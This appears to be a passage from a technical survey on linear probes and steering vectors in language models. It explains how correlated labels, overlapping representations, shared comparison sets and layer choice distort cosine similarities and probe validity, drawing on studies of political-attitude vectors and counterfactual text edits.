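Mixed cases help principal component analysis less than they help the difference of means. If a researcher pairs left and right statements at random, the weight on v relative to u in the first principal component is 0.60 at r = 0.4 and 0.89 at r = 0.8, compared with 0.40 and 0.80 for the difference of means. This happens because the first principal component is the direction of greatest spread, and any change in social attitude within a pair adds spread along v, whether the change is to the left or the right.

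If the researcher always subtracts right from left, without the flip, the method removes the shift that all the pairs share, which here is u. The change in social attitude still varies from pair to pair, so the first principal component is v, the social direction, even though the researcher labelled every pair by economics.

### When the model's own directions overlap

So far u and v have been perpendicular. Now let their cosine similarity be c. Balanced labels still make the difference of means equal to u, but u itself now responds to social attitude, as the first section showed. When both causes are present, changing only the social attitude moves the difference-of-means score by

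(r + c) / (1 + rc)

as a fraction of the change that the economic attitude produces. With r = 0.4 and c = 0 the fraction is 0.4, and with r = 0 and c = 0.4 it is also 0.4. When both are 0.4 it is 0.69. The formula treats r and c identically, so the size of the effect cannot tell a researcher whether the examples or the model caused it.

With low noise, a regression probe can also correct for overlap between u and v. It approaches the direction u − cv, which is perpendicular to v and so ignores social attitude. The best direction for reading economic attitude is then no longer u. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes this as a shearing of the data, which makes the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary differ from the direction of the concept. The probe also discards the part of u that lies along v, which shrinks the gap between the economic classes relative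 to the noise, to 80% of its size at c = 0.6 and to 31% at c = 0.95.

Marks and Tegmark argue for the difference of means partly on these grounds, and their steering results fit the argument. They added truth directions to Llama 2 models' activations for false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated the false statements as true with as much confidence as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions learned from statements about cities scored 0.77 with the difference of means and 0.13 with logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. Overlap between truth and other concepts could explain the gap in the smaller model, but the experiment did not measure that overlap.

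### Why correlated text might cause overlap

When a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features. When features always appeared together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions if there were enough dimensions. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between sets. Correlation alone therefore does not force two directions together. It can keep them apart, because overlapping features interfere most when both are active at once.

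With less room, the networks placed correlated features side by side. When features were active often enough, some pairs collapsed into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, and the network dropped the difference between them, (a − b)/√2. For political attitudes, the equivalent would be to keep a statement's overall left–right position but lose whether it is left on economics or on social issues. This would be an efficient way to save space because, in the toy model, the variance of T + N is (1 + r)/(1 − r) times the variance of T − N, which is nine times as large at r = 0.8.

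Real text has a more complicated pattern of correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. A network with 200 dimensions grouped related words together. The grouping weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that is usually used to train language models too. A network needs large weights to keep features apart and filter out the interference, but it needs only smaller ones if it uses the correlations between features.

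Prieto and colleagues call the benefit *constructive interference*. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, then "December" in a passage helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". The effect was extreme for words associated with the Beatles, which the network could hardly reconstruct when they appeared alone but reconstructed much better among related words. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it. When a passage breaks the usual pattern, the overlap instead produces a false signal for something that is not there. If a language model stored political attitudes this way, a mixed case would break the pattern and produce such a signal. The network could also suppress false signals, so overlap does not always lead to a wrong output.

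Other evidence comes from word embeddings, an older type of model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on which words appear near it. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that if attributes such as gender and royalty affect a word's neighbours independently, each attribute gets its own direction. We would therefore expect u and v to be perpendicular if economic and social language were unrelated, but in text by politically engaged writers the two kinds of language are probably related.

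Removing the sentences that mention both economic and social issues might not separate their representations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. The pattern survived because the use of many other words also depends on the season. Party names and other political vocabulary could connect economic and social attitudes in the same way, even if no sentence mentioned both taxes and abortion.

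Broad distinctions may also account for more of the variation than finer ones. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) proves that, for an idealised family tree of words, the leading components separate the main branches, such as animals and plants, and later components separate finer ones, such as birds and fish. The paper also reports the same order in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model. If "left versus right" works like a main branch, it would account for more of the variation than the distinction between economic and social issues. This is only an analogy, because political attitudes don't form a family tree.

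If correlated data cause overlap, different models should overlap in similar ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between features across ten small models trained from different starting points. When the features were uncorrelated, the angles in different models had an average correlation of 0.17 to 0.18. When correlations extended across the whole set of features, this rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. Finding the same overlap in two language models is therefore weak evidence that the concepts belong together, since both models may have learned it from similar text.

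These experiments make it plausible that economic and social attitudes overlap in a language model, especially when dimensions are scarce, but none of them measured that overlap. The first results on superposition also show that a network with enough dimensions may keep correlated concepts separate.

### The two causes in a simulation

The formulas explain much of Klein's simulation in the first section. For perpendicular directions and 90% agreement, the toy model predicts that changing the nuisance moves the difference-of-means score by 0.8 of the gap between the target classes, close to the 0.75 in the simulation. The numbers need not match exactly, because Klein's noise was stronger in some directions than in others. Klein also fitted logistic regression with several penalties and partial least squares, another regression method, and these were about as sensitive to the nuisance as difference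 of means. The formula for regression probes predicts this when there is a lot of noise, as there was in the simulation.

Noise can also explain why AUROC barely fell in the simulation as growing overlap made the scores more sensitive to the nuisance. In the toy model with σ² = 1, increasing the overlap from 0 to 0.8 raises the difference-of-means score's sensitivity to the nuisance from 0 to 0.8, but lowers AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.74. Noise already causes most of the ranking errors, so the nuisance adds few new ones. A probe that first removed an estimate of the nuisance direction v lost more AUROC in Klein's simulation, up to 0.09, because removing v also removes the part of u that overlaps with it.

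In the simulation, Klein could change the nuisance alone by adding or subtracting exactly v, whereas rewriting a sentence nearly always changes something else. In real restaurant reviews, where the target was much easier to decode, logistic probes picked up much less of the overlap than in the simulation.

### What happens without mixed cases

If the two labels always agree, T equals N and the toy model becomes

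x = T(u + v) + noise

The examples now determine only the sum u + v. Any other pair of directions with the same sum would produce the same data, so adding examples or reducing noise cannot identify the right pair. The last row of the table shows this for the regression probe, which gives u and v equal weight at both noise levels.

A researcher who assumes that the true economic and social directions are perpendicular and equally long still cannot identify them from that assumption alone. In two dimensions, two pairs remain possible, and they differ only in which direction is economic and which is social. In a space of several thousand dimensions, infinitely many pairs fit. The researcher needs other information, such as a social direction learned from texts with no economic content.

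Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that completely correlated concepts can't be separated without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of examples in which the concepts don't go together are enough. In practice, noise means many more are needed. They generated sentences with known sentiment, subject area, tense and voice, and made pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, increasingly correlated in the training data. Probes on two small language models identified the concepts about equally well at correlations up to about 0.5, which corresponds to 75% agreement between balanced yes/no labels, and less well at higher correlations.

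## What do correlations between learned vectors reveal?

The toy model fixed the true directions in advance, but a researcher studying a real network has only the learned vectors. A common check for confounding is to measure how closely these vectors align. Papers often call this correlation analysis, although they usually report the cosine similarity between two vectors, not a correlation between labels. Hu and colleagues used this analysis to argue that their vectors separate political concepts that a single left–right axis combines. The cosine is easy to compute, but several different things can make it high or low.

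### How the analysis works

A researcher chooses a layer, learns one vector per concept and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. Papers usually show the results as a heatmap. The similarities mean little without the correlations between the labels in the training examples. If two labels correlate at r = 0.4, for instance, that correlation alone can produce a cosine of about 0.69, so that value would not be evidence that the concepts overlap in the model.

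The researcher also needs to know what cosine to expect by chance. The simplest baseline is the cosine between two random directions, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts this standard deviation at 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between vectors for real concepts vary much more, so a cosine of 0.1 can be far beyond the random baseline and still be ordinary for concept vectors. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the cosines between vectors for 500 concept words in Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.28, about 20 times the value for random directions in that model. Even a cosine of 0.2 between two political vectors would not be unusual in that collection.

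One likely reason is that activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the cosine between two vectors drawn at random from that distribution has a standard deviation of roughly

√(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

If 50 directions shared all the variance equally, this would be 1/√50, or 0.14, however many dimensions the model has.

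Shuffling the labels gives a better baseline, because the resulting vectors come from the same activations as the real ones. If the researcher shuffles the economic and social labels separately, the cosines centre on zero, and their spread shows how large a cosine chance can produce. If the researcher instead keeps each statement's two labels together and moves the pair to another statement, the labels still correlate at r. The expected cosine is then about r, even though neither vector has anything to do with politics, because both vectors contain the same random variation among the statements and the correlated labels weight it in similar ways.

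Noise can also make a cosine too low. To check for this, a researcher can split the examples into random halves and learn the vector from each half. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), most vectors had a cosine of at least 0.91 between halves, but some image vectors for emotions and spatial relations had cosines of only 0.45 to 0.84. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 between halves, a true cosine of 0.9 between the two vectors will appear as about 0.45. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes a version of this check for 1,036 concepts, which compares each vector with its nearest neighbour across separate halves so that shared noise can't make them look alike. In all three models, every concept was at least 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as noise alone would explain.

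A vector averaged over pairs of examples can be stable and still match the individual pairs poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* therefore recommends measuring the cosine between the vector and each pair's difference in activations. If these cosines are low, the differences point in many directions, and the vector may not represent any single concept.

### Four political dimensions in eight models

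Hu and colleagues built their dataset from the 8values political quiz and 970 news headlines on AllSides, a US website about media bias. They took one left-leaning and one right-leaning concept from the quiz for each of four dimensions, and each dimension had its own topics.

| Dimension | Left | Right | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Economy and jobs, taxes, banking and finance |
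| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

GPT-4o then wrote left and right statements about each headline, roughly 10,000 in total. The prompt had it play an assistant with a given political leaning that supported a particular idea, such as progressive taxation. One headline reported that share prices were soaring while the public remained gloomy. The left-leaning statement said that growth was unevenly shared and called for stronger government intervention, while the right-leaning one blamed excessive intervention and proposed a flat tax.

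Hu and colleagues ran the statements through eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each. They learned vectors at each layer using the difference of means, the first principal component (RepE) and logistic probes.

Hu and colleagues base their main finding on the RepE vectors in Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 8, the vectors for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85, although economic equality is a left-wing concept and civil authority a right-wing one. At layer 28, the cosine similarity was −0.17. They conclude that the early layers confound the two concepts and that their method disentangles them in deeper layers.

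The version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 keeps both numbers but makes them harder to interpret. Its heatmap now has a key that lists only liberty, progress, authority and tradition. None of these is economic, so it is unclear which pair the two numbers describe. The text also calls tradition and authority left-leaning, although the framework defines both as right-leaning.

### How well the vectors detect and steer

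Comparing vectors is only useful if they capture the concepts. The table shows how accurately each method classified held-out statements as left or right. Each figure is an average over the four dimensions, using the best layer for each dimension. Guessing would give about 0.50.

| Model | Difference of means | RepE | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-3B | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
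| Llama3-8B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-1B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The probes were accurate in all eight models, though always least accurate on the civil dimension. RepE was close to chance in four models, even at its best layer. Cosines between RepE vectors within those models would reveal almost nothing about political concepts, because the vectors barely capture them. RepE worked much better in Llama3-8B, where its best-layer accuracy was 0.94 for the economic dimension and 0.79 for the civil one. Hu and colleagues do not report RepE's accuracy at layer 8, where they found the cosine of 0.85.

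They also compared their four specialised probes in Llama3-8B with a single left–right probe trained without distinguishing between dimensions. The single probe did reasonably well on held-out statements of the same kind, but its accuracy fell on new statements based on the 8values quiz and AllSides' Rate Your Bias test. The specialised probes' accuracy stayed high. The new statements were not fully independent of the training data, because the quiz had also supplied the training concepts and AllSides had supplied the headlines.

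One part of this comparison may even be evidence against separation. Hu and colleagues tested each specialised probe on its own dimension and then on the whole set of new statements. A purely economic probe should do badly on statements about religion or abortion, which have no economic content. The better the probe classifies these statements as left or right, the more likely it has learned a general left–right distinction.

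Hu and colleagues used RepE vectors to steer Mistral-7B, one of the models in which RepE detected the concepts poorly. They asked the model how inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, it gave arguments on both sides. Steered left, it challenged the legitimacy of inheritance on the grounds that it doesn't reflect personal effort. Steered right at a strength of 2, it replied, "That's absolutely right!" and praised inheritance. At 2.5, its text broke down into repeated words such as "support" and "agree". The published version lists the leftward strength as 1.5, whereas the preprint lists 2 for the same answer.

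Agreeing with this question is the right-wing answer, so the vector could have been making the model more agreeable instead of more right-wing. Another example counts against that explanation. When the input was a statement that taxes on the rich should rise to help the poor, steering the model to the right moved its likely next words towards "negative". In the last two layers, "subject" replaced it, which can lead to a reply that the question is subjective. Neither example shows whether economic steering changes social attitudes, because Hu and colleagues did not test it on social questions.

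High detection accuracy does not validate the steering vectors either, because the detection and steering vectors come from different activations. For detection, Hu and colleagues added the words "The leaning is" after each statement, which improved accuracy more than any other prompt change they tried. They left these words out for steering.

### Does the falling cosine show separation?

The sign of the 0.85 is uncertain. A principal component has no natural positive end, because u and −u capture the same spread. The researcher has to decide which end means "left", usually by checking where the left-leaning statements fall. Hu and colleagues set the positive end to left by default, but this is only reliable if the vector separates left from right well. If only one of the two vectors had the wrong sign, the correct cosine would be −0.85. Equality would then point away from authority and,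 if liberty is the opposite of authority, towards liberty. That would match the usual association between the economic left and the civil left, so the confound would no longer be strange.

Even with the right sign, a high cosine between equality and authority could reflect something the two ideas share. Both can involve a more active state, and "regulation" appears in the keyword lists for both. Market and liberty can both involve a less active state. In a plot of activations at layer 20, Hu and colleagues found market statements mixed in with liberty statements. They treat this as a confound between left and right, but the two positions go together in libertarian thought.

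The fall to −0.17 is just as ambiguous, because each dimension has its own topics. Pairing statements by headline cancels much of what they share, but not the particular ways in which left and right disagree about that headline, such as progressive against flat taxes, or bodily autonomy against the sanctity of life. Suppose the vector for each dimension consists of a shared left–right part of length g and a part of length s that is specific to its topics, with all these parts perpendicular. The cosine between two dimensions is then

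g² / (g² + s²)

If s is 0.42 times g, the cosine is 0.85. If s grows to twice g, the cosine falls to 0.20, even though g, the shared part, has not changed. Growth in s could therefore explain most of the drop, but not the negative sign. A useful control would be to learn separate vectors for taxes and banking, which both belong to the economic dimension. If their cosine also fell sharply between layers 8 and 28, differences in topic would explain the drop better than differences in political dimension.

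Hu and colleagues also partly assumed the separation they set out to show. In the preprint, they write that their dimensions do not overlap, so they assume the activations for different dimensions are disentangled. The main text of the published version omits this sentence, but the approach is the same. Separate sets of statements do not guarantee separate concepts. The prompt for GPT-4o described a left-leaning assistant, not one that was left-wing on economics and neutral on everything else. The persona experiments showed that models asked to move on one political scale tend to move on others too. One sample statement against removing gender identity from Iowa's civil rights code belongs to the society dimension but appeals to civil liberties and civil rights laws, which are central topics of the civil dimension.

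Each statement has a label for only one dimension, so nobody can compute the correlation between economic and social labels in this dataset. Computing it would require rating the economic statements for social attitude and the social statements for economic attitude. Without those ratings, there is no expected cosine to compare with 0.85 or −0.17. Hu and colleagues do not report a shuffled-label baseline either.

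Finally, no step in the method separates the vectors. It applies the same formulas at layer 28 as at layer 8, without removing one concept from another or holding one constant. If the vectors really are further apart at layer 28, that is because the model's activations change with depth. A researcher could choose a later layer for this reason, but the difference is not evidence that four-dimensional labels separate the concepts.

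### Cosines change with depth

The cosine between two vectors can also change greatly between layers for concepts unrelated to politics. In *ORBIT* (2026), Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues learned difference-of-means vectors for five conversational tones. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". The vectors for the same pair of tones could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. They conclude that the choice of layer changes the pattern of interference between vectors but does not eliminate it. Results from a single pair of layers can therefore be misleading, so a researcher should plot the cosine at every layer, together with the accuracy of both vectors.

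Vectors learned for the same concept at different layers may also represent slightly different things. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested this in image classifiers by moving an activation along the "striped" vector at one layer and checking whether the effect at the next layer matched that of the "striped" vector learned there. The effects did not match, and even a vector optimised to match left some error. The paper suggests that different layers represent different components of a concept. Likewise, the "equality" vectors at layers 8 and 28 may represent slightly different concepts.

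Vectors from distant layers can be similar. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between Gemma 3 12B vectors for three kinds of cue in the prompt, although the vectors came from layers between 12 and 41. But in a comparison across datasets, a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the others.

### Shared comparison sets and common components

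How the researcher picks the negative examples can produce a high cosine between unrelated concepts. Suppose the average activations for two concepts are a and b, and the researcher subtracts the same average n of neutral texts from both. If a, b and n are perpendicular and equally long, then

cos(a − n, b − n) = n·n / (a·a + n·n) = 0.5

Vectors for two unrelated concepts can have a high cosine if they were learned against the same neutral texts, because both point away from those texts. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), all AXBENCH concepts in the same genre shared their negative examples, and the median cosine between their vectors was 0.73. A researcher who learned "economically left" and "socially left" against the same neutral texts could get a high cosine for this reason alone. Contrasting left with right, as Hu and colleagues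 did, avoids the problem.

Nicolson and colleagues found a milder case in images of skin lesions. When they used images without any vascular structures as negatives, the vectors for regular and irregular structures had a cosine of 0.11. That cosine is small, but the vector for regular structures had a zero or negative cosine with every other concept's vector, so the closest one was the vector for its opposite, irregular structures. The pattern disappeared when they used random images as negatives, but then the vectors detected the medical concepts poorly.

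Shuffling labels can help estimate how much of the similarity between vectors comes from a shared comparison set. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studies several ways in which a medical model fails, each represented by a vector that contrasts wrong answers with correct ones. On average, 88% of each vector lay along a common wrong-versus-correct direction. Shuffling the failure labels among the wrong answers 10,000 times still gave an average of 63%, so only the excess over 63% is evidence that the failures are unusually similar.

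Comparing raw activations instead of differences creates a similar problem. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports an average cosine of 0.75 between two random text activations at the middle layers of UniAR, a model of text and images. The activations share a large component unrelated to their content. Taking a difference of means removes any part that is the same in every activation, but a researcher comparing raw activations has to subtract the overall average first.

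### The choice of inner product

Even with good vectors, the angle between them depends on how one measures it. To choose the next word, a language model computes the dot product of its final activation λ with an output vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. If someone multiplies all the output vectors by an invertible matrix A, and all the final activations by the inverse transpose of A, the dot products stay the same:

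(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ

A model can make exactly the same predictions with different angles between its output vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to put activations and output vectors into a common space.

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing the measure of angle according to meaning. They call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense, according to the summary in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). A word can be male or female, and English or French, in any combination. Economic and social attitudes also meet this definition, since a statement can combine them in all four ways. A *causal inner product* is one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) gives the usual formula as

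⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This gives less weight to the directions in which those vectors vary most. Lee and colleagues report that, with this measure, Park, Choe and Veitch found perpendicular directions for causally separable features such as gender and translation from English to French.

However, perpendicular directions are weak evidence here. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concludes that later results of this kind, for categories and hierarchies, are trivially true in spaces with so many dimensions. It shows that random concept vectors also come out perpendicular, and that the geometric shapes reported for animal categories appear even with a random, untrained output matrix.

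Adjusting for covariance can also hide the overlap that a researcher studying confounding wants to find. Suppose the researcher uses the same formula, but with the covariance of the labelled activations. In the toy model with little noise, the adjusted cosine between the two difference-of-means vectors is then r, the label correlation, which the researcher already knew. It doesn't depend on c, the cosine between the model's own directions. If the labels are balanced and c is 0.8, the adjusted cosine is 0, while the ordinary one is 0.8.

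The ordinary cosine can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because both depend mostly on the first number. If these were an economic and a social vector, their scores would rank texts in nearly the same order. The correlation between the two scores on real texts is therefore worth reporting alongside the cosine.

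### Testing one vector on the other concept

Nicolson and colleagues propose a more direct test that uses the other concept's examples. They call the vector v₁ for one concept *entangled* with a second concept if

v₁·a > v₁·b

for every activation a from an example that has the second concept and every activation b from an example that lacks it. Their term covers confounded vectors as well as overlap in the model. An economic vector would be entangled with social attitude if every socially left statement scored higher on it than every socially right one. In other words, the economic vector would detect social attitude with an AUROC of 1.

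Few real vectors would meet such a strict condition, but the AUROC measures how close they come. A value near 0.5 means that the economic score does not rank statements by social attitude. The AUROC also depends on the test statements. If the two labels agree in 90% of them, a perfect, purely economic vector will have an AUROC of 0.90 for social attitude, because most socially left statements are also economically left. The researcher therefore needs test statements in which economic attitude is constant or balanced across social attitudes.

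To see how correlated concepts affect the vectors, Nicolson and colleagues generated three versions of an image dataset of coloured shapes, differing only in the association between red and triangles, and trained a classifier on each. For each concept, they learned several vectors using different random negative examples, and they averaged the cosines. The label correlations below assume that all permitted combinations of colour and shape were equally common.

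| Version | Label correlation between red and triangle | Cosine between their vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of colour and shape occur | 0 | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red | 0.5 | Small and positive |
| All triangles are red, and nothing else is | 1 | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

The cosines rise with the label correlation, as expected. But both the classifier and the labelled examples changed between versions, so the experiment can't show which caused the rise. When only triangles could be red, every red example used to learn the "red" vector was also a triangle.

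Mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, often had negative cosines. Nicolson and colleagues explain that the vector for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". We would expect this from the labels alone, because three equally common colours that never occur together have pairwise correlations of −0.5. A negative cosine can therefore be a sign of confounding, just as a positive one can.

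Entangled vectors also led to a false explanation of the classifier's behaviour. Nicolson and colleagues used TCAV, which measures how often a small step along a concept vector makes a class more likely. In the version where only triangles could be red, a step along the "red" vector often made "striped triangle" more likely, although colour is irrelevant to that class, because the vector also partly represented "triangle". The classifier probably did not rely on red, since it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

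### What a high or a low cosine allows a researcher to conclude

Suppose an economic and a social vector both detect their concepts well, and their cosine is 0.8, far above the shuffled-label baseline. Steering along either vector then also moves activations along the other, by 0.8 of the distance, which is a good reason not to treat them as separate controls. The researcher can't tell from the cosine whether the overlap came from correlated labels, a shared comparison set or the model itself. If the labels in the training examples were balanced and each vector had its own comparison set, overlap in the model or an idea shared by both concepts becomes a more likely explanation.

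A low cosine shows only that the two vectors point in different directions at that layer, not that the concepts are unrelated. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) examines vectors for mathematical structures and for their parents, the more general structures above them. Its reported values correspond to a cosine of only about 0.08 to 0.10 between a concept and its parent, even though the two are related by definition. The cosine between unrelated concepts is about 0.02.

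Vectors with a low cosine can still do the same job. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors to make a model treat a meaningless code name as a particular function, such as division by four. Vectors trained from different random starting points had low cosines with each other, although they served the same purpose. These vectors came from optimisation, which can find many solutions, so the problem may be smaller for vectors computed as differences of means.

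Steering a model on different tasks offers another kind of evidence, because it tests how a vector affects the model's behavior. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model along directions learned from US politicians' voting scores. The effect carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating votes. Zhang infers that the model has several partly separate political representations, but differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

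Nor does a low cosine show that either vector is pure. Suppose a researcher learns the economic vector from politicians' statements, with a label correlation of 0.4, and the social vector from a population where the correlation is −0.4. If the model's true directions u and v are perpendicular, the differences of means are

economic: u + 0.4v, social: v − 0.4u

Their dot product is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular, yet each responds to the wrong attitude 40% as strongly as to the right one. This can happen whenever each concept has its own set of examples, as in the dataset of Hu and colleagues. The heatmap would show the two concepts as perfectly separate, but changing only a statement's social attitude would still change its economic score.

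## Can an accurate probe still measure the wrong mixture?

Researchers usually judge a probe by how well it predicts the labels of new examples. If it ranks economically left statements above economically right ones, they treat its score as a measure of economic attitude. This doesn't follow. In the first section's example, social attitude added half a point to an economic score without lowering its AUROC. Klein proves the general case in two lines by comparing two scores, where T and N are again 1 or 0 for the target and the nuisance:

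s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every example with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every example with T = 0 scores at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but changing N while holding T fixed changes only s₂.

AUROC can stay high even when α is greater than 1, meaning the nuisance moves the score more than the target does. Ranking errors then occur only when a positive example without the nuisance is compared with a negative example that has it. If the labels agree in a share ρ of the test examples, AUROC is 1 − (1 − ρ)², which is 0.99 at 90% agreement and 0.75 at 50%. A score that gives social attitude twice the weight of economic attitude could therefore rank politicians' statements almost perfectly but be mediocre on a balanced set.

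### Discriminant validity

Psychologists face the same problem with personality and ability tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a new test should agree with other measures of the same trait (*convergent validity*) and should not agree too closely with measures of traits it is meant to differ from (*discriminant validity*). Their classic example of a test that failed is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching subtests of a general mental test, so the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

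Two good measures can still correlate if the traits they measure do, as economic and social attitudes do among politicians. Klein therefore asks whether a score depends on the nuisance once the target is held fixed. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for a looser requirement, that an algorithm should predict the intended outcome better than the unintended one. For instance, a tool for diagnosing depression should predict depression better than anxiety. An economic probe could pass that test and still respond to social attitude.

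*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced tasks that only the probe itself can learn, to test how much of its accuracy comes from its own flexibility. A probe that reads social attitude instead of economic attitude would still pass this test, because the activations do contain information about social attitude.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) describe a closer parallel in *Beyond Decodability*. Many words belong almost exclusively to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may be recognising individual words instead. To separate the two, they predict activations from many features at once and measure how much worse the prediction gets without each feature. In their text and speech models, grammar and vocabulary each improved the prediction beyond what the other contributed. This method needs no edited texts, but it can't show how a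 particular probe's score would respond if only one attribute of a text changed.

### Changing one attribute of a text

Klein tested that response by editing texts to change the nuisance while keeping the target fixed. The main experiments use four target-nuisance pairs.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits that passed the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% of 210 |
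| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% of 1,561 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation, such as "not" or "never" | 58% of 1,427 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First-person words, such as "I" or "my" | 68% of 1,083 |

The restaurant reviews come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), for which paid workers rewrote one aspect of a real review and left the rest alone. In the paper's toy example, the lobster changes from excellent to terrible, but the waiter stays rude. Five other people then labelled each version.

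The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). A language model, gpt-oss-120b, swapped the subject's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. *Bias in Bios* found that occupation classifiers still showed gender bias after such explicit cues were removed, so the swaps probably leave some subtler signs of gender.

For the product reviews, the same model added or removed the nuisance by paraphrasing. It changed "doesn't work" to "fails", for example, and "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

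Two language models judged each edit without knowing which text was the original or which attribute should have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the target attribute was unchanged, the text was still fluent, and its meaning had not changed in any other major way. Both models also had to judge that the nuisance attribute had changed, except in the product reviews, where Klein checked this with a word list.

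Human labels on the restaurant reviews make it possible to check the judges. By those labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits judged, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. When Klein planted errors in accepted edits to the biographies and product reviews, at most 10% of reversed opinions, changed occupations and garbled texts passed both judges. Subtler errors were harder to catch. Up to 18% of changes in the strength of an opinion passed, and two other models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong. One of the judges was also the model that wrote the biography and product-review edits, and no humans checked those edits. The results for negation are therefore the least certain.

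Klein recorded activations at seven depths in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and averaged them over each text. For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, which use no nuisance labels: differences of means, logistic regressions with various penalties, and partial least squares regressions with various numbers of components. For another 35 probes, Klein removed an estimate of the nuisance direction before fitting a logistic regression. Each training sample contained 2,000 texts, and the two labels agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. Even 90% is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

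The main measure is the *counterfactual shift*, the same fraction that Klein used in the simulation:

shift = (average change in score when only N flips) / (average score when T = 1 − average score when T = 0)

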